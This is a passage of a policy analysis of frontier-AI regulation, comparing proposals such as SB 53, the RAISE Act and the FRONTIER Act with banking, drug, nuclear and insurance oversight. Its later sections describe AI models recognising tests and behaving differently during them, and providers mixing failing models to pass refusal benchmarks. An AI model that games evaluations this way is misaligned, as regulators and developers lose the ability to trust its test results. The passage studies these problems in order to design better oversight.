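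*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws the same lesson from banking, that supervisors can discover a risk without acting on it. It proposes agreeing in advance that a dangerous test result will immediately bring tighter controls. This might have led Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors to act sooner, but it works only if everyone accepts the test.

Verifiers hired by the developer would depend on it more than government examiners would. But the examiners' agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and the examiners would need protection from the White House as well as from the industry.

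### Approval before release

The FDA's experience suggests that companies hand over evidence more readily when they can't sell without permission. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such permission for an AI model. A developer has to publish a report on a new model, but it can do so on the day of release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could issue emergency orders suspending a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. It could renew a 90-day order only with a new finding. If the developer challenged an order, the Secretary would have to justify it. The developer might therefore gain by withholding evidence the Secretary needs, whereas a drug company loses by withholding evidence because it has to prove its own case.

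The full approval process for drugs would be difficult to copy for AI models. A drug trial can compare how many patients survive with and without the treatment, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a model will help cause a catastrophe. Delays would also do harm, as they do with medicines. A government could limit that harm by requiring approval only for models that show a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into protected networks without help.

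Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI developer can profit from an unreleased model straight away by having it write code or help design the next model, whereas a drug company can't profit from a medicine before approval. Internal models may also be more dangerous than released ones. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies build to comply with any request, and internal systems that can start training runs or change experimental code.

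Users, researchers and competitors notice problems with a released model, but they can't examine an internal one. The 2025 Senate bill would let officials demand a model's code and training data, but they would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York can see from its register which companies to watch, but not which models they are running.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that term. The quarterly summaries contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. Neither state has an independent way to verify those conclusions, and officials, like Chubu's regulator, see only what the company chooses to submit.

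Kwon and Casper think the EU's rules probably cover most internal models, because the AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. That reading is untested. Even if it's right, officials would mainly see a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures, since the detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market.

An internal model may also have no launch date. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then gives it a little more training or a new tool every day. The company can call each change minor, yet by March the model may have abilities that nobody has assessed. The state laws largely let the developer decide when changes are big enough to disclose. The FRONTIER Act gives part of that decision to the verifier. If the verifier found that changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, it would have seven days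 to report this.

Kwon and Casper suggest two other triggers. A law could apply once the company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with fewer safeguards. This trigger is closely tied to the danger, but officials would have to trust the company's description of what the model does. A threshold for the total computing power spent running the model would be easier to check, but it could cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that does very little.

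### An industry body with penalties

INPO's inspections had the most effect when the NRC was prepared to close a plant, while Responsible Care did little to reduce pollution when its members assessed themselves. Hassabis's standards body would therefore need expert inspectors and a state agency willing to act on their findings. Industry funding wouldn't necessarily make it ineffective, since INPO also relies on its members' fees.

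AI developers share some of the interests that united nuclear operators. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. Developers may also share technical weaknesses. Mehta points out that a trick for getting round one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company's own review can catch up. A body shared by the developers could warn them all within hours.

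Competition makes this harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. In 1979 most American electric utilities were local monopolies, so a utility lost few customers by admitting a mistake to another. AI developers sell to the same customers and compete for the same researchers. The leading companies could also use their standards body to keep out newcomers, or to agree on standards that none of them finds inconvenient. Giving public members votes and letting the government reject weak standards would reduce that danger.

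### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, but like a fine, it can't take more than the company has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, so a safety measure that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year to it.

If the law makes the developer insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium is $100 million a year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the insurer can see that the developer has halved the risk, the premium falls by $50 million, and the developer has ten times as much reason to adopt the safety measure. If the insurer can't tell, the premium stays the same, and insurance can make the developer less careful than it would be without insurance, which economists call moral hazard.

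Trout asks when insurance improves safety more than it undermines it. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced premiums to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to improve safety where a disaster would mainly hurt people who aren't the company's customers, because ordinary competition does little to prevent such harm.

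Trout recommends requiring AI developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

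SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced do not require such insurance. SB 813's original defence against lawsuits would have weakened liability, unless the certifiers were strict enough to prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have prevented. The main difficulty with Trout's plan is setting the premium. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but an AI insurer would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. An insurer owned by a few developers might also choose an estimate that is too low.

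### Tests that a model can recognise

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software could. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built, so regulators could get an explanation by threatening to withhold approval. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently in tests, in which case no threat could make the developer disclose it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that transparency rules work well when the obstacle is a trade secret but lose much of their value when the system itself games the evaluation. Even full access to a model's internal numbers and training records wouldn't solve that problem. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on a comparison of six forms of AI oversight in which Rost was the only rater. The pattern strengthens the case for examining records of a model's ordinary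 work, which are the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road.

Even without deception, a provider may pass a test by luck or clever design. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) found the mathematical condition under which a regulator who sees only test results can keep out every provider that fails the standard without driving away any that meets it.

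Bad providers passing the tests by luck is the easier problem to solve. The regulator can charge an entry fee and grant licences whose value depends on the test results. Suppose a good result earns a licence worth $50 million, and a bad provider has a 10% chance of getting one while a good provider has a 95% chance. If the fee is $10 million, the bad provider stays out because its expected earnings of $5 million are less than the fee. The good provider enters because it expects to earn $47.5 million before the fee.

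Mixing models is harder to prevent. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses 100% of the biology requests and 85% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But if the provider sends each request to one of them at random, the combined service refuses 92.5% of both kinds and passes, though neither model has improved.

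Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can achieve both aims only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. Checklists of separate tests often break the rule about mixtures. In the example, the regulator could stop the mixing by requiring an average above 95% across the two tests. It would then reject a single model that refused 92% of each kind of request, although that model met the original standard.

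The proof assumes that providers weigh costs and gains rationally and that test results reflect how the service normally behaves. It therefore helps against a provider who games the rules, but a model that detects the test and behaves differently during it can still pass.

### Measuring the danger and keeping up

Gujarat's auditors measured pollutants, which a second engineer could measure again. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act are instead asked to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. The Act defines catastrophic risk to include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

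There is no agreed way to estimate such a risk, and a few years without a disaster wouldn't show which of two verifiers had judged it better. The standard could also permit enormous risks. On a simple reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits would pass even if it had a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, since the expected damage is only $100 billion. The people who benefited might not be the ones who suffered the damage.

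Mehta proposes some rough measures, including one that takes the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave and multiplies them by scores for the testers' independence and access. A thousand hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if they can examine the model's internals, but 200 if they can only send it questions. Mehta calls the access scores placeholders. The measure could show that a company had barely tested a model, but even a high total wouldn't show that the model was safe.

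Any of these schemes would also need experts, who are scarce outside the developers. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

New rules also take time. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once Commerce licensed the first verifier with room for a client, the biggest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill early in 2027, compulsory assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028, after Sam Altman's target date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher at OpenAI.
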